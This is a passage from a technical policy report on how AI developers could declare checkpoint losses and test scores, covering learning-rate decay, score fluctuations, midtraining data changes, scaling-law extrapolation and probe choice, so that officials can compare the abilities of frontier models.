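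Developers need to know the rules before training starts, because nobody can measure a checkpoint that the developer didn't save. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) had this problem when studying how models learn grammar in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*. In Pythia, a set of open models with 154 intermediate checkpoints each, rapid learning began within about the first 100 million tokens. They couldn't check whether this was also true of Olmo 3, because its developers had released no checkpoints from that early in training.

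### Why an unfinished model looks worse

A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually performs worse than the final model from a run that ended at that point. The reason is the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters.

Developers normally begin with a warm-up, raising the learning rate from near zero to its peak (over the first 2,000 steps for Olmo 3). A high rate lets the model learn quickly. But each batch is a small sample of the data, so each update partly reflects that batch's peculiarities, which moves the parameters somewhat randomly. While the rate is high, these movements keep the parameters from settling where the loss is lowest. Developers therefore lower the rate towards the end of training, which shrinks the movements and reduces the loss.

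In a cosine schedule, the rate falls along half of a cosine wave. Ignoring the warm-up, the rate after a fraction s of the run is:

$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})(1+\cos \pi s)$$

The final rate, η_min, is commonly a tenth of the peak, η_max. If A used this schedule for 15 trillion tokens, its rate at 5 trillion would be 77.5% of the peak. In a run planned for 5 trillion tokens, the rate would have fallen to 10% of the peak by that point.

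Other developers hold the learning rate constant after the warm-up and lower it only in a final cooldown phase. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) gives 20% of training as a common length for this phase. Every checkpoint from before the cooldown comes from training at the full rate.

Qi and colleagues took checkpoints at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run and compared them with models whose entire training run was 20 billion or 40 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

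| Model | General tests | Level 1, one answer | Level 1, best of 16 | Level 2, one answer | Level 2, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, finished | 46.43% | 2.75% | 17.85% | 3.36% | 15.10% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07% | 2.52% | 11.44% | 1.90% | 12.64% |
| 40 billion tokens, finished | 49.38% | 2.97% | 17.96% | 3.36% | 14.88% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06% | 1.37% | 9.38% | 2.68% | 8.72% |

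On general tests run before fine-tuning, the checkpoints were only about 0.3 points behind the finished models. On Level 1 problems, the 40-billion-token checkpoint had about half the pass@16 (best of 16) of the finished model. The checkpoints' pass@16 also fell between 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, while the finished models' scores barely changed. An official with only the checkpoints might wrongly conclude that further training was making the model worse at mathematics.

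The size of these gaps is uncertain, since the models were small and solved very few problems on the first try. Qi and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to the unfinished schedule and partly to repeated data that the checkpoints had missed. But the checkpoints did worse in every comparison, so a declaration shouldn't mix finished and unfinished models without labelling them.

### Decay branches and correction formulas

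A developer can get a comparable figure by copying a checkpoint, training the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate (a "cooldown"), and measuring the result. The main run continues from the original checkpoint. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model trained with a constant learning rate and a cooldown matched one trained on a cosine schedule on common benchmarks. Benchmark scores also rose during the cooldown.

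*Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), an astrophysics paper that uses the same method, gives its cost. If a branch starts after k tokens and the decay makes up a fraction c of the branch's total length, the extra training is:

$$\text{extra tokens} = \frac{ck}{1-c}$$

With c = 0.2, a branch from A's checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens needs another 1 trillion tokens to produce a finished 5-trillion-token model, which takes 6.7% of the main run's compute. Finished models at an eighth, a quarter and half of the run would together take 17.5%, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about $4.4 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used. Ettinger and colleagues considered regular branches feasible for a 7-billion-parameter model but too expensive for their larger one. To monitor the larger model, they instead averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps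 apart.

The rules would have to fix the length of the decay and the final learning rate. Otherwise, developers could choose settings that favored either loss or benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, lowering a cosine schedule's final learning rate to near zero improved loss but could hurt benchmark scores.

Unfinished checkpoints may be good enough for ranking closely related models. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared runs of a 100-million-parameter model that differed in warm-up length, and the runs ranked mostly the same before and after learning-rate decay. But A and B may use quite different schedules, and one may have lowered its learning rate much further than the other by the same checkpoint.

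Estimating the effect of learning-rate decay with a formula can take less compute than training a separate decay branch from a checkpoint. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that decay improved loss by a nearly constant 2.45%, with an uncertainty of 0.138 percentage points. These models generate text by gradually removing noise instead of predicting the next token, so the percentage may not apply to A and B. If it did, decay would lower a checkpoint's loss from 1.95 to about 1.90. That change of about 0.05 is larger than the 0.03 that would indicate a real difference between their recipes.

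Other formulas handle a wider range of schedules. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) predicts the whole loss curve for a new schedule from fewer than three training curves. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) starts from a run with a constant learning rate and needs one fitted constant, which worked across model sizes and schedules. That test used images, so it is weaker evidence for language models.

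A reasonable compromise is to correct most checkpoints with a formula and finish one real branch to test the formula. A branch that ends an eighth of the way through the run uses 2.5% of the run's compute. The developer should also declare the uncorrected figures, so readers can apply a better formula later. These formulas correct loss, but Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on mathematics scores is much less regular.

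### Scores that rise and fall

Test scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, studied seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They saw persistent fluctuations in all nine kinds of task except machine translation. The models' answers to individual questions often switched between right and wrong.

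They measured this in two ways over the last 20% of checkpoints. Mean total variation is the average change in score between neighbouring checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{MTV}=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}|S_{t+1}-S_t|$$

Here m is the number of checkpoints and S_t is the score at checkpoint t. The instability score instead compares the models' answers, x_t, with each other:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\left(1-\mathrm{sim}(x_t,x_{t+1})\right)$$

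The similarity, sim, is 1 when two answers are identical. If a model gives a different wrong answer to a question at every checkpoint, its score on that question doesn't vary, but its instability score is high. Neither measure fell consistently as models got larger, so an official can't assume that a frontier model's scores are steady.

The 13-billion-parameter model's overall score had a mean of 47.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions and 2.1 for examinations. These standard deviations include any real improvement over the period, so they slightly overstate the noise. Even so, if the fluctuations are independent, the difference between two multiple-choice scores has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a 4-point gain between checkpoints could easily be chance.

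Nishida and colleagues tried two remedies. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints raised the overall score to 48.3 in one setting and cut its standard deviation to 0.4. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they also combined the answers of several checkpoints by vote, which made individual answers steadier but required running every checkpoint.

Their mathematical argument explains why the scores are steadier. If neighbouring checkpoints are similar enough, the averaged model's score is close to the average of their separate scores, which varies less than any one of them. The argument doesn't explain why the average score rose. Averaging probably cancels some of the random movement in the parameters, much as decay does. That would explain both the rise and why Ettinger and colleagues could use averaging in place of a branch, which takes more compute.

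Developers should test several neighbouring checkpoints and report the mean and standard deviation of their scores. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) does this with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps over the second half of training, and calls an improvement stable only if its mean is larger than its standard deviation. Developers can also report a score for averaged weights, but should label it separately because the training run never produced a model with those weights.

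### When the training data changes

Noise averages out, but a change of data can put the model on a different curve. Many developers finish pre-training with a short stage, often called midtraining, on text chosen to improve particular abilities. Olmo 3's developers first used mostly web pages, academic documents and code. They then switched to 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, programming, question answering and worked reasoning, and finally trained the model on long documents. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results:

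| Stage just finished | Total tokens | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 19.8 | 62.3 |
| Midtraining | 6.0 trillion | 59.8 | 31.9 | 66.9 |
| Long documents | 6.05 trillion | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.9 |

The mathematics score more than doubled while the amount of training increased by less than 2%. No curve fitted to the first stage could have predicted this. Training loss also jumps at the switch, though loss on a shared text does not. After the switch, loss on a shared text may fall faster if the text is mathematics, and more slowly or not at all if it is ordinary prose.

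Developers usually lower the learning rate during midtraining, so that decay could explain part of the gain. But the data mattered a great deal in experiments by Ettinger and colleagues, who trained on 100 billion tokens with three mixtures. The mathematics score was 27.5 with a mixture that left out mathematics, code and reasoning, 57.3 with the final mixture, and 60.8 with one that favoured those subjects.

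OLMo 2, the previous generation, showed a similar break. *How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo 2 checkpoints on writing instructions for everyday procedures. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.84 to 10.43 over the last fifth of main pre-training, then to 22.29 after midtraining.

Some developers also merge several models at this point, so the final model isn't the last point of any single run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that averaging models trained on the same midtraining mixture in different orders consistently beat the individual models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports the same result from merging three models trained on slightly different mixtures.

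The rules should therefore require a checkpoint immediately before and after every change of data, and readers should extrapolate only within one stage. Decay branches should use the main run's data, since a developer could otherwise raise a branch's mathematics score by adding mathematics data. The developer can also run the late stage from earlier checkpoints to see how it affects models at different levels of training. For Olmo 3, each such run would use less than 2% of the main run's compute.

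### Extrapolating from three checkpoints

Even with finished branches and unchanged data, three checkpoints give only a rough prediction. Suppose A declares these losses on the shared text, each with a standard deviation of 0.002:

| Compute | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.875 trillion | 1.929 |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.75 trillion | 1.914 |
| 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.5 trillion | 1.902 |

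The official wants to predict the loss at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, where A's run ends. Within a run, the Chinchilla formula reduces to a constant plus a term that shrinks by the same factor whenever the amount of data doubles. The improvements therefore shrink by that factor too. Here they are 0.015 and 0.012, so the factor is 0.8 and the next improvement should be 0.0096:

$$L_4 = L_3 - \frac{(L_2-L_3)^2}{L_1-L_2} = 1.902-\frac{0.012^2}{0.015}\approx 1.892$$

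This looks precise, but small errors in the measurements have a large effect. If the middle loss were 1.912, the prediction would be 1.896. If it were 1.916, the prediction would be 1.887, and improvement would seem to be speeding up. To combine the errors, the official multiplies each measurement's noise by how strongly the prediction depends on it:

$$\sigma_4 \approx \sigma\sqrt{(q^2)^2+(2q+q^2)^2+(1+2q)^2}$$

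With q = 0.8 and σ = 0.002, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.007, about 3.5 times that of each measurement. Allowing for noise in the final measurement too, any declared loss between about 1.878 and 1.907 would be within two standard deviations of the prediction. The top of that range is above the last checkpoint's loss, so the official couldn't be confident that the second half of training had helped.

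If the official already knew the factor of 0.8 from the same developer's earlier models, they would only need to fit the curve's height and floor. The standard deviation would fall to about 0.0026, and the plausible range would narrow to between 1.886 and 1.899. Most of the uncertainty in the first estimate comes from estimating the curve's shape from three points.

Using unfinished checkpoints would add more error than the noise does. If decay lowers loss by 2.45%, the prediction would be about 0.047 too high, which is nearly seven times the prediction's standard deviation. The same method would be even less reliable for test scores. If each checkpoint's score has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, as in the multiple-choice results above, the predicted score would have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

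### What each entry should record

A loss or test score from a checkpoint is useful only if the reader knows how the developer produced that checkpoint. Each entry should include:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Position | Training stage, step number, tokens seen and compute spent, with the counting rule |
| Identity | Cryptographic fingerprint of the saved weights and of the optimizer's state |
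| Learning rate | Rate at the checkpoint, peak rate and the planned schedule |
| Type of model | Unfinished checkpoint, decay branch or average of several checkpoints |
| Branch or average | For a branch, its start, length, final rate, data and extra compute; for an average, the checkpoints in it |
| Data | Mixture in use, order of the data, and any change since the previous entry |
| Loss | Bits per byte for each domain of the shared text, before and after any correction, with the formula |
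| Test scores | Mean and standard deviation over neighbouring checkpoints, and how many the developer tested |

Open developers already publish much of this. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model from a released checkpoint. The checkpoint's label gave the stage, the step (1,907,359) and the number of tokens (4,001 billion). The researchers also had the optimizer's state, the order of the data and the learning-rate schedule, which fell from about 7.4 × 10^-5 to zero. A verifier would need the same details to retrain the model between two declared checkpoints.

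## Choosing the tests to run on checkpoints

The rules must specify which tests to run on the reference checkpoints, as well as where those checkpoints fall. A test can measure whether the model answers correctly, how much probability it gives to the correct answer, or how closely its predictions follow an expert's written solution. The last two can show progress while the model still gets every question wrong.

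Take a multiple-choice question about a ferry that makes six trips a day with 45 passengers on each. How many passengers does it carry in three days? The correct option is 810, and an expert's solution is ten tokens long. Two successive checkpoints might do as follows:

| Measurement | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Option the model prefers | 270 (wrong) | 270 (wrong) |
| Probability of "810" | 0.001 | 0.003 |
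| Probability of all four options together | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Share of that total on "810" | 25% | 37.5% |
| Expert's tokens that were the model's first choice | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Accuracy is zero both times, while every other measurement improves. Such improvements are worth declaring only if they predict correct answers later.

### Accuracy on standard tests

Accuracy is the easiest result to interpret, but it is uninformative until a model does better than guessing. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how early accuracy can show which of two models will turn out better. They trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they tested whether small models could predict which collection produced the better 1-billion-parameter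 model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Models with 150 million parameters, which use about 2% as much compute, predicted the better collection about 80% of the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

Checkpoints from partway through a run were as reliable as finished smaller models that had used the same compute, which is encouraging for checkpoint probes. But models of the same size in this experiment followed the same learning-rate schedule. A and B may have followed different schedules, so they would still need decay branches.

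Some tests became informative with much less compute than others. ARC-Easy could identify the better collection with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. HellaSwag was uninformative until compute passed a threshold, and BoolQ was barely informative even for checkpoints of the largest models. When runs of a 1-billion-parameter model differed only in their random starting point, accuracy on most tests had a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so small gaps in accuracy are weak evidence of a real difference.

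Developer A's first reference checkpoint, at 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would have used about 7,500 times as much compute as the largest of these models. It should score well above chance on most such tests and may score close to perfect on some. Accuracy is more likely to be a poor measure on the hardest tests, such as olympiad programming, where an early checkpoint may solve almost nothing.

### Predicting hard tests from easier ones

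One way round this is to predict performance on a hard test from scores on easier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this by fitting one law to many existing models instead of training a new series. The law has three equations:

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

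$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

In the first equation, B is the error of model m on standard test i, and S is a short list of numbers that describes the model's general abilities. The weights γ show how much each test depends on each ability. The second equation relates these abilities to the logarithm of training compute, C, within a family f of models that differ in size but are built in much the same way. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute.

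The third equation predicts the error E on a harder task. The function σ⁻¹(E) is ln(E/(1 − E)), so error follows an S-shaped curve as ability improves. The equation uses the same β and α for every family and doesn't include compute or the recipe, so a reader could use it for a model whose developer had disclosed only its test scores.

Ruan and colleagues checked the first equation on 77 base models from 21 families, using eight tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all the tests and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three explained about 97%.

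For the second equation, they plotted the first component against the logarithm of compute. Each family's points lay close to a straight line, and compute explained over 90% of the variation.

Ruan and colleagues tested the third equation by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. They usually fitted it to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and tested it on 30 with more. On four tasks, such as unscrambling words, where other researchers had described the ability as appearing suddenly, accuracy followed a smooth curve. The components predicted accuracy much better than compute or model size did. The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were accurate on these tasks.

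The best-known result concerns agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues used a separate set of instruction-tuned (post-trained) models and fitted their law without the top 10% on each of two collections of agent tasks. The held-out models included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The law predicted their scores accurately from models that did much worse, and it gave considerable weight to HumanEval, a programming test. This suggests that a short programming test can help predict how well models perform as agents, but the evidence is a handful of held-out scores from finished products.

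A reader can also use the law to express a difference in ability as a difference in compute. Suppose σ⁻¹(E) falls by 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute within the Llama 2 family, and is 0.36 lower for A's model than for B's. Then a Llama 2 model that matches A's would need about twice as much compute as one that matches B's. If B's error on the hard task is 50%, A's should be about 41%.

In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) questions what the components measure. Kearns argues that the main component largely reflects model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Principal component analysis also doesn't account for errors in the scores, which can come from wrong answer keys or from test questions in the training data. The components may therefore fit the chosen tests better than they describe abilities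 that carry over to new ones. Kearns proposes a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, and which accounts for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the observational law did.

This criticism matters when the official compares A with B. The 97% applies to variation among models of very different sizes, and the three components may capture much less of the difference between two frontier models with equal compute. But the components must measure more than size, because parameter counts didn't predict results on the four supposedly sudden tasks as well as the components did.

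These laws were fitted to finished models, so using them on checkpoints requires separate evidence that they work there. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, unfinished checkpoints were only slightly behind finished models on general tests but much further behind on mathematics. Checkpoints may therefore have combinations of scores unlike those of any finished model in the fit. Midtraining could cause the opposite mismatch by abruptly raising mathematics scores. A regulator could cheaply test whether the laws work on checkpoints by using open models such as Olmo 3. It would enter each checkpoint's standard scores into a law fitted to finished models, then compare the predicted hard-task scores with the checkpoint's real ones.

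### The probability of a correct answer

On a hard test, the probability a model gives to the correct answer can rise before its accuracy does. Magnusson and colleagues repeated their comparison of text collections with several probability-based measures, including the probability of the correct answer and its share of the probability given to all the options. For small models, these measures identified the better collection at least as often as accuracy did. They made MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, MBPP and HumanEval, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's compute.

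On five of the ten multiple-choice tests, small models gave better predictions when the measure ignored how probability was divided between right and wrong options. Even the total probability of all the options was useful, though it can't show whether the model prefers the correct one. This total measures only the format part of the loss (see the earlier section on tokenizers). Early in training, a model probably learns to give plausible answers before it learns to choose between them, so more plausible answers are an early sign that it will learn to choose.

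However, these models differed in their data, while A and B also differ in their tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that changing the tokenizer mostly affects the format part, so a rise like that from 0.004 to 0.008 in the ferry example could reflect a new tokenizer instead of progress. The share given to the correct option is safer for comparing developers, even if it becomes informative later. It is available only for multiple-choice questions, because when a model writes its own answer, too many different strings reach the same result for anyone to add up their probabilities.

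Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used answer probabilities to predict the accuracy of two larger models from a model ladder, a series of small models trained with the same architecture and data mixture as a larger one. Their ladder had 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths. The targets were two OLMo 2 models before midtraining, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, just under 1% of the two targets' combined compute.

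They first predicted each target's loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, from its parameters and tokens, using an equation of the same form as the Chinchilla formula. They then converted that loss, L, into accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

The constants a, b, k and L₀ set the height, floor, steepness and midpoint of an S-shaped curve. Checkpoints and finished models from the ladder tended to fall on the same curve for each test, which directly supports using this probe on checkpoints.

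On four of eight tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the predicted accuracy was within 2 points for both targets. The average error across all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Predicting accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, without the loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points. (The direct law of Krajewski and colleagues did much better, but used larger runs and a fixed number of tokens per parameter.)

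When loss on correct answers was the intermediate step, the smaller target's predicted accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, was off by 16.9% of its true value. Using loss on general web text instead reduced the error to 1.4%. ARC-Challenge was one of the noisier tests. Across tests, the variation in loss between a small model's last ten checkpoints had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the larger model's predicted accuracy. A regulator can therefore identify many unreliable tests in advance by running them on neighbouring checkpoints of a small open model.

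### The probability of a whole solution

Mathematics and programming tests usually ask for a written solution, which makes guessing nearly useless and early scores very low. Allowing more attempts can help. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, its pass@1 is 0.1%, but its pass@1,000 is about 63%. However, generating that many answers to every problem at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute.

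Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, found that the probability of a reference solution can stand in for some of this sampling. They used eight checkpoints from each of eight Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. For each problem, they calculated the probability that the model gave to the reference solution supplied with the test, then averaged these probabilities to get G. They related G to pass@k with this equation:

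$$-\log(\mathrm{pass@}k)=\xi_0(k)+K_0(k)\,[-\log G]^{\kappa(k)}$$

The constants ξ₀, K₀ and κ depend on the number of attempts. On GSM8K, their estimates stabilized even when the largest checkpoint in the fit had used about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. The constants in a law based on compute stabilized only when the fit included checkpoints within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

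Stable constants didn't produce better forecasts. When Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's GSM8K results, their overall error was comparable to that of laws based on compute or on parameters and tokens, though slightly lower for small k and slightly higher for large k. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable over a factor of only about 100 in compute. The experiment covered one model family, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't know how far the result generalises to other tests.

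The relationship is much weaker when tokenizers differ. In the comparison of Meister's models described earlier, the strongest correlation between loss on reference answers and test scores was −0.30. An official could use this probe to follow A's progress across checkpoints, but shouldn't conclude from a small difference that A is better than B.

### Statistics on expert solutions

The probability of a solution combines every token into one number, although most tokens reveal little about reasoning. Nearly any model can predict a comma. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead calculate many statistics from the model's predictions as it reads an expert's solution. Each one is a weighted average:

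$$\Phi=\frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here m is a measurement at token t and w is the weight of that token. For example, m could be 1 when the model gives the expert's token the highest probability and 0 otherwise, and w could be larger for rare tokens. In the ferry solution, predicting "810" would count for more than predicting an equals sign. Ten measurements and eight weightings give 80 statistics, all from one pass through the text and without the model having to generate anything.

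Patel and colleagues tested whether these statistics could rank 18 reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tests were six difficult benchmarks of mathematics, science, professional knowledge and programming, and the expert solutions came from three strong open models. In each round, they fitted a ranking method to four benchmarks, using 60% of the models, and measured how well it ranked all 18 on the other two:

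| Basis for the ranking | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert model's probabilities | 0.33 |
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| One statistic chosen from the 80 | 0.54 |
| Three statistics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

The 0.81 correlation applies to unfamiliar benchmarks but mostly familiar models, because the final ranking included the models used in the fit. The method also has to be fitted on several benchmarks. With only one, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on the number of models used.

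In a second experiment, they used the DataDecide models to rank the 25 text collections. The best of the 80 statistics was a weighted count of how often the expert's token was among the model's top five choices. It ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, whereas accuracy needed about 10,000 times more compute to do as well. A regulator that had to choose a statistic in advance might get worse results.

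The third experiment is the closest to a checkpoint probe. Patel and colleagues took checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model and fitted curves relating accuracy to a statistic, web-text loss or compute. They then tested the curves at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error on ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points with the statistics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute.

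The error varied widely between tests. On HellaSwag, it was 0.3 points with the chosen statistic and 9.4 with loss. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it was 6.9 points with the statistic and almost zero with compute. The statistics gave the smallest error on five of the ten tests. These results come from one model and don't include forecasts of accuracy on difficult reasoning tests. For those, Patel and colleagues showed only that the statistics themselves follow smooth curves during pre-training. They report no forecast across the switch to midtraining.

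### Why web-text loss ranked the models badly

The 0.36 seems to conflict with the much stronger correlation, about −0.95, that Huang and colleagues found between loss and ability. But the experiments differed in almost every respect that earlier sections found to matter:

| | Huang and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 31 base models | 18 models after post-training |
| Text | Matched to the ability | General web pages |
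| Unit | Bits per character | Loss, with no conversion per byte or character described |
| Scores | Average of several tests in one area | Single difficult benchmarks |
| Correlation | Pearson | Spearman |

Tokenizers may explain part of the gap. The 18 models come from six base families, and 112 of the 153 possible pairs contain models from different families. If the loss was averaged per token, it wasn't a fair way to compare models with different tokenizers.

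Post-training is probably a larger problem. It can greatly improve reasoning while leaving loss on web pages unchanged or making it worse. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, for example, are the same size and from the same base family, but have different post-training. Their loss on web text can't be expected to show which model's post-training improved its mathematics more.

In the one comparison available, using better-matched text didn't solve the problem. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of only 0.27 for loss on expert solutions, compared with 0.52 for loss on web text. This is some evidence against relying on loss, but tokenizers and post-training could have distorted both figures. The learned rankings were open to the same distortions and still reached 0.81, so the models' predictions contain information that average loss misses. The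 rankings also had the advantage of being fitted to benchmark scores, unlike the loss figures.

The 0.36 is therefore a good reason not to rank finished reasoning models by web-text loss. It is much weaker evidence against ranking base checkpoints by bits per byte on well-matched text. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could measure base models this way, give them all the same post-training, and see how well each measurement predicts the final scores.

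### Probes or shared held-out loss

The main advantage of probes is that they can test the specific tasks a regulator is worried about, such as programming. Their results also make sense to readers who have never heard of cross-entropy. Held-out loss, however, covers a much wider range of text, so it can reveal a general improvement that a small set of tests would miss. The ARC-Challenge result also shows that the more specific measurement isn't always the better predictor.

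The tests need similar amounts of computing, provided they don't require long answers. Patel and colleagues needed about two hours to generate one set of answers to 100 problems, but less than five minutes to calculate their statistics for a model on a benchmark. People's time matters more. A holder can collect new web pages and papers automatically, but someone has to write new test questions, check the answers and provide expert solutions. If a language model writes those solutions, developers that trained on similar model-written text will have an unfair advantage.

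Contamination is a more serious problem for probes because tests are short and many are public. Averaging the probabilities of reference solutions, as Schaeffer and colleagues do, would be especially risky in a declaration. If a checkpoint gives each of 128 solutions a probability of 10^-20, the average probability G is also 10^-20, and −ln G is 46.1. If the model then memorised one solution perfectly but learned nothing about the other 127, −ln G would drop to 4.9. Averaging the logarithms instead would lower the figure only from 46.1 to 45.7. The rules should require averaging the logarithms even when the questions are secret, since one leaked solution could otherwise greatly distort the result.

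A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing its questions. For example, it could train the model heavily on the expected answer format shortly before a reference checkpoint, which would raise the probability of correct answers without improving the model's choices. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the link between reference solutions and pass@k would hold under heavy optimization. Developers could also report results selectively. Kearns cites research showing that this distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The rules should therefore require results from every listed probe at every reference checkpoint and keep some questions secret. Developers can tune for held-out loss too, but improving it on eight or more kinds of fresh text at once is harder without building a better model.

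Tests also become obsolete faster than held-out text does. Even the Pythia models solved nearly every sampled GSM8K problem at least once when given 10,000 attempts, so a test scored that way could hardly distinguish stronger models. Loss has no maximum score, although differences shrink as models approach the entropy of the text. The rules could keep held-out loss as the permanent series and replace tests as they stop distinguishing models. Developers would run both the old and new tests on the same checkpoints for one cycle, so that readers could relate the two sets of scores.

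## Estimating the finished model's abilities from the declared figures

The official comparing Developers A and B has to use their compute totals, losses and test scores to estimate what each finished model can do. We can test this method on real models whose scores are already public. But few developers publish all three figures, and outsiders often can't calculate the loss themselves, because companies that sell API access to a model don't usually reveal the probabilities needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives this as its reason for comparing loss mainly among DeepSeek's own models.

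The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains nearly everything needed for such an estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the same software to test its own base model and two rivals, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The models are old, but interpreting the figures for newer models involves the same problems.

### Three base models with published figures

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
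|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 72 billion | 37 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Bits per byte on the Pile | 0.542 | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 82.7 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 41.5 | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 89.2 | 84.8 | 88.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (examinations) | 52.8 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.5 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
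| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.0 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 15.5 | 12.9 | 19.4 |

The compute totals use the 6ND formula. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues calculated the Llama total. The Qwen total assumes the model was trained on all 18 trillion tokens Alibaba has reported for the Qwen2.5 family.

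Compute alone gives a badly wrong estimate of ability here. Training Llama took nearly 12 times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the tests in the report and scored 12.6 points higher on MATH. Only Llama exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so an official who used that threshold as a filter would have examined Llama and passed over a base model at least as capable.

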